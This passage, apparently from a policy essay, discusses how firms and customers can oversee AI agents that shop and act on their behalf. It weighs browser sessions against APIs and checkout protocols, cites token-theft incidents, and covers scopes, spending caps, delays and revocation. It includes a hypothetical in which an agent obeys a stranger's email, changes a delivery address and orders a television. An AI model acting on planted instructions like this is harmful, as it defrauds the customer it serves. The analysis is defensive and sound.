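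People do pay attention in some circumstances. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests, perhaps because a plan shows what the agent is trying to do. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* describes a study in which the proportion of people who chose to share data automatically fell from about 83% to 74% when the assistant brought in data that didn't belong in the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic found experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. Good oversight may therefore require agents to ask fewer questions and to ask them when the answer matters.

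### Actions that look harmless one at a time

Even a careful person can approve something dangerous if the request leaves out the context. Suppose an agent reads an email claiming the customer has moved, changes the delivery address at a supermarket and orders a television. The email service records an opened message, the supermarket records a new address and an order, and the card issuer records an ordinary purchase. Every step is within the agent's permissions, and only someone who knew that a stranger wrote the email could tell the order was a theft.

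*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that, for approval requests in general, the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. The agent provider has the fullest record, because its agent visited all three services. But it can't see what happened inside each company's systems, and if the customer uses two agents from different providers, each provider has only part of the record. Likewise, with the stolen token, Context.ai saw the break-in and Vercel saw the result, and connecting the two took information from both companies.

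The customer often sees less of what an agent does than anyone else involved. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software professionals and surveyed 115 about their use of agents. They understood the agents mainly through the results and logs they could review, and were less sure what the agents did out of view. Households have less experience with logs and less time to read them.

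When the agent uses the browser, the shop's log shows the customer changing the address and ordering the television. If the customer later disputes the payment, the bank may have no record to settle who should bear the loss.

### What a firm can control on each route

| The firm's power | Browser agent in the customer's session | API with a token for the agent | Checkout protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
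| Identify | Only if the agent identifies itself or the firm detects it | The customer who consented and, if registration is reliable, the app | The agent provider it deals with, if the provider proves its identity |
| Limit | Whatever it limits for the customer, plus the rate of requests | Functions, spending and requests, separately for the agent | Checkout functions only; the payment token fixes the shop, maximum amount and expiry |
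| Log | The agent's and customer's actions mixed together | Each request made with the agent's token | The order and payment, but not why the agent chose the item |
| Revoke | End the session, which signs the customer out too, and perhaps require a new password | Cancel the agent's token, which may take effect only when it expires | Reject unused payment tokens or stop dealing with the provider |

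The table shows what each route makes possible, but a badly built API may provide little of it. For example, a server with a single permission scope for the whole account hardly limits what the agent can do, although it gives the firm a better log than a browser session does.

This supports the claim that a well-built interface is safer than a refusal that leaves agents working inside the customer's session. The Drift case partly illustrates this. Salesloft and Salesforce were able to cut off the thieves at hundreds of organisations in one day without cancelling every employee's login, and the records of what the thieves had copied survived. Nobody could have done this as cleanly if Drift had used employees' passwords.

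The Drift breach is also evidence on the other side, because the thieves had to break into only one company to get all those tokens. If a browser agent runs on the customer's own computer, its provider holds no such collection for thieves to steal, but if it runs in the provider's cloud, the provider may still store many customers' logins. Opening an interface can also create new flaws. Asana's MCP server would not have exposed anyone's files if Asana had refused to let agents in.

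Refusing access to agents is the safest policy if a firm can keep them out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 of a shop's customers want to use agents, and that an agent causes an average loss of $10 in a browser session but $1 on a well-built interface. If the shop refuses all agents but 2,000 get in anyway, it loses $20,000. If it opens an interface, and 9,000 customers use it while 1,000 stay with the browser, it loses $19,000. The interface is then slightly safer and lets five times as many customers use agents. But if the shop could keep out all but 1,000 agents, refusing would reduce its losses to $10,000.

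The claim is therefore right about each agent that moves from the browser to the interface, but not always about the firm's total losses. It is strongest for small shops that can't detect browser agents, and weakest for companies such as Amazon that can block many of them. A firm could also offer an interface and block agents that try to avoid it. The proposed AI AGENT Act is written for agents that enter through a separate "door", as Davis Wright Tremaine puts it, where a platform could impose security conditions and revoke access. The bill doesn't deal with agents that control a customer's browser.

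### Safeguards and what they cost the customer

Narrow scopes would have helped most in the Vercel case. If the office suite had been able to open only the documents it was working on, a stolen token would have exposed those documents rather than the employee's whole Google account. An employer can also stop staff from granting broad permissions to outside apps. With narrow scopes, however, the agent has to ask again whenever a task needs more access, and users who get too many requests go back to approving everything. Scopes therefore work best when they match whole tasks, such as "reorder groceries", so that one approval covers a normal week.

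Spending caps need almost no attention after the customer sets them. A $100 weekly cap would block the $600 coffee machine, and a customer who wants the machine can raise the cap in about a minute. A cap doesn't prevent actions that cost no money, such as giving out an address.

A shop could hold any order to a new address for 24 hours and tell the customer through a channel the agent can't use, since an agent that manages the customer's email could read or delete the warning. Most weekly shopping goes to the usual address and wouldn't have to wait, but an urgent present sent to a friend's address for the first time would arrive a day late. A delay helps only if the customer can notice the problem in time. It would do little against a data theft like the one at Drift, where the affected companies had no order to check and the copying went on for more than a week.

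Reversible actions let people correct mistakes they didn't prevent. A file service can keep deleted files for 30 days, and a shop can let customers cancel an order until it packs the goods. Extra storage is cheap, but free cancellation costs a shop more if it sells fresh food. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing people whether they can undo an action before they approve it. That would let them approve harmless requests quickly and save their attention for permanent ones, such as deleting the timesheet in Yan's experiment. Nobody can take back an address or a private message once a stranger has read it, so agents should need separate permission to share such information.

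Quick revocation limits how long a failure lasts. Short-lived access tokens help, but the Drift thieves had also stolen refresh tokens, which an app uses to get a new access token when the old one expires, so someone has to cancel the permission itself. Customers need a dashboard like the one the EU plans to require of banks, with a button that works immediately, and the firm needs a way to cancel all of one provider's tokens at once. Revocation also disrupts people whose agents were working properly. When Asana's server came back, users had to reconnect it, and a household that cut off its shopping agent would have to do its own shopping. Mills reports that some banks are already planning for the aftermath of a serious failure, including how to secure customers' accounts and restore their access quickly.
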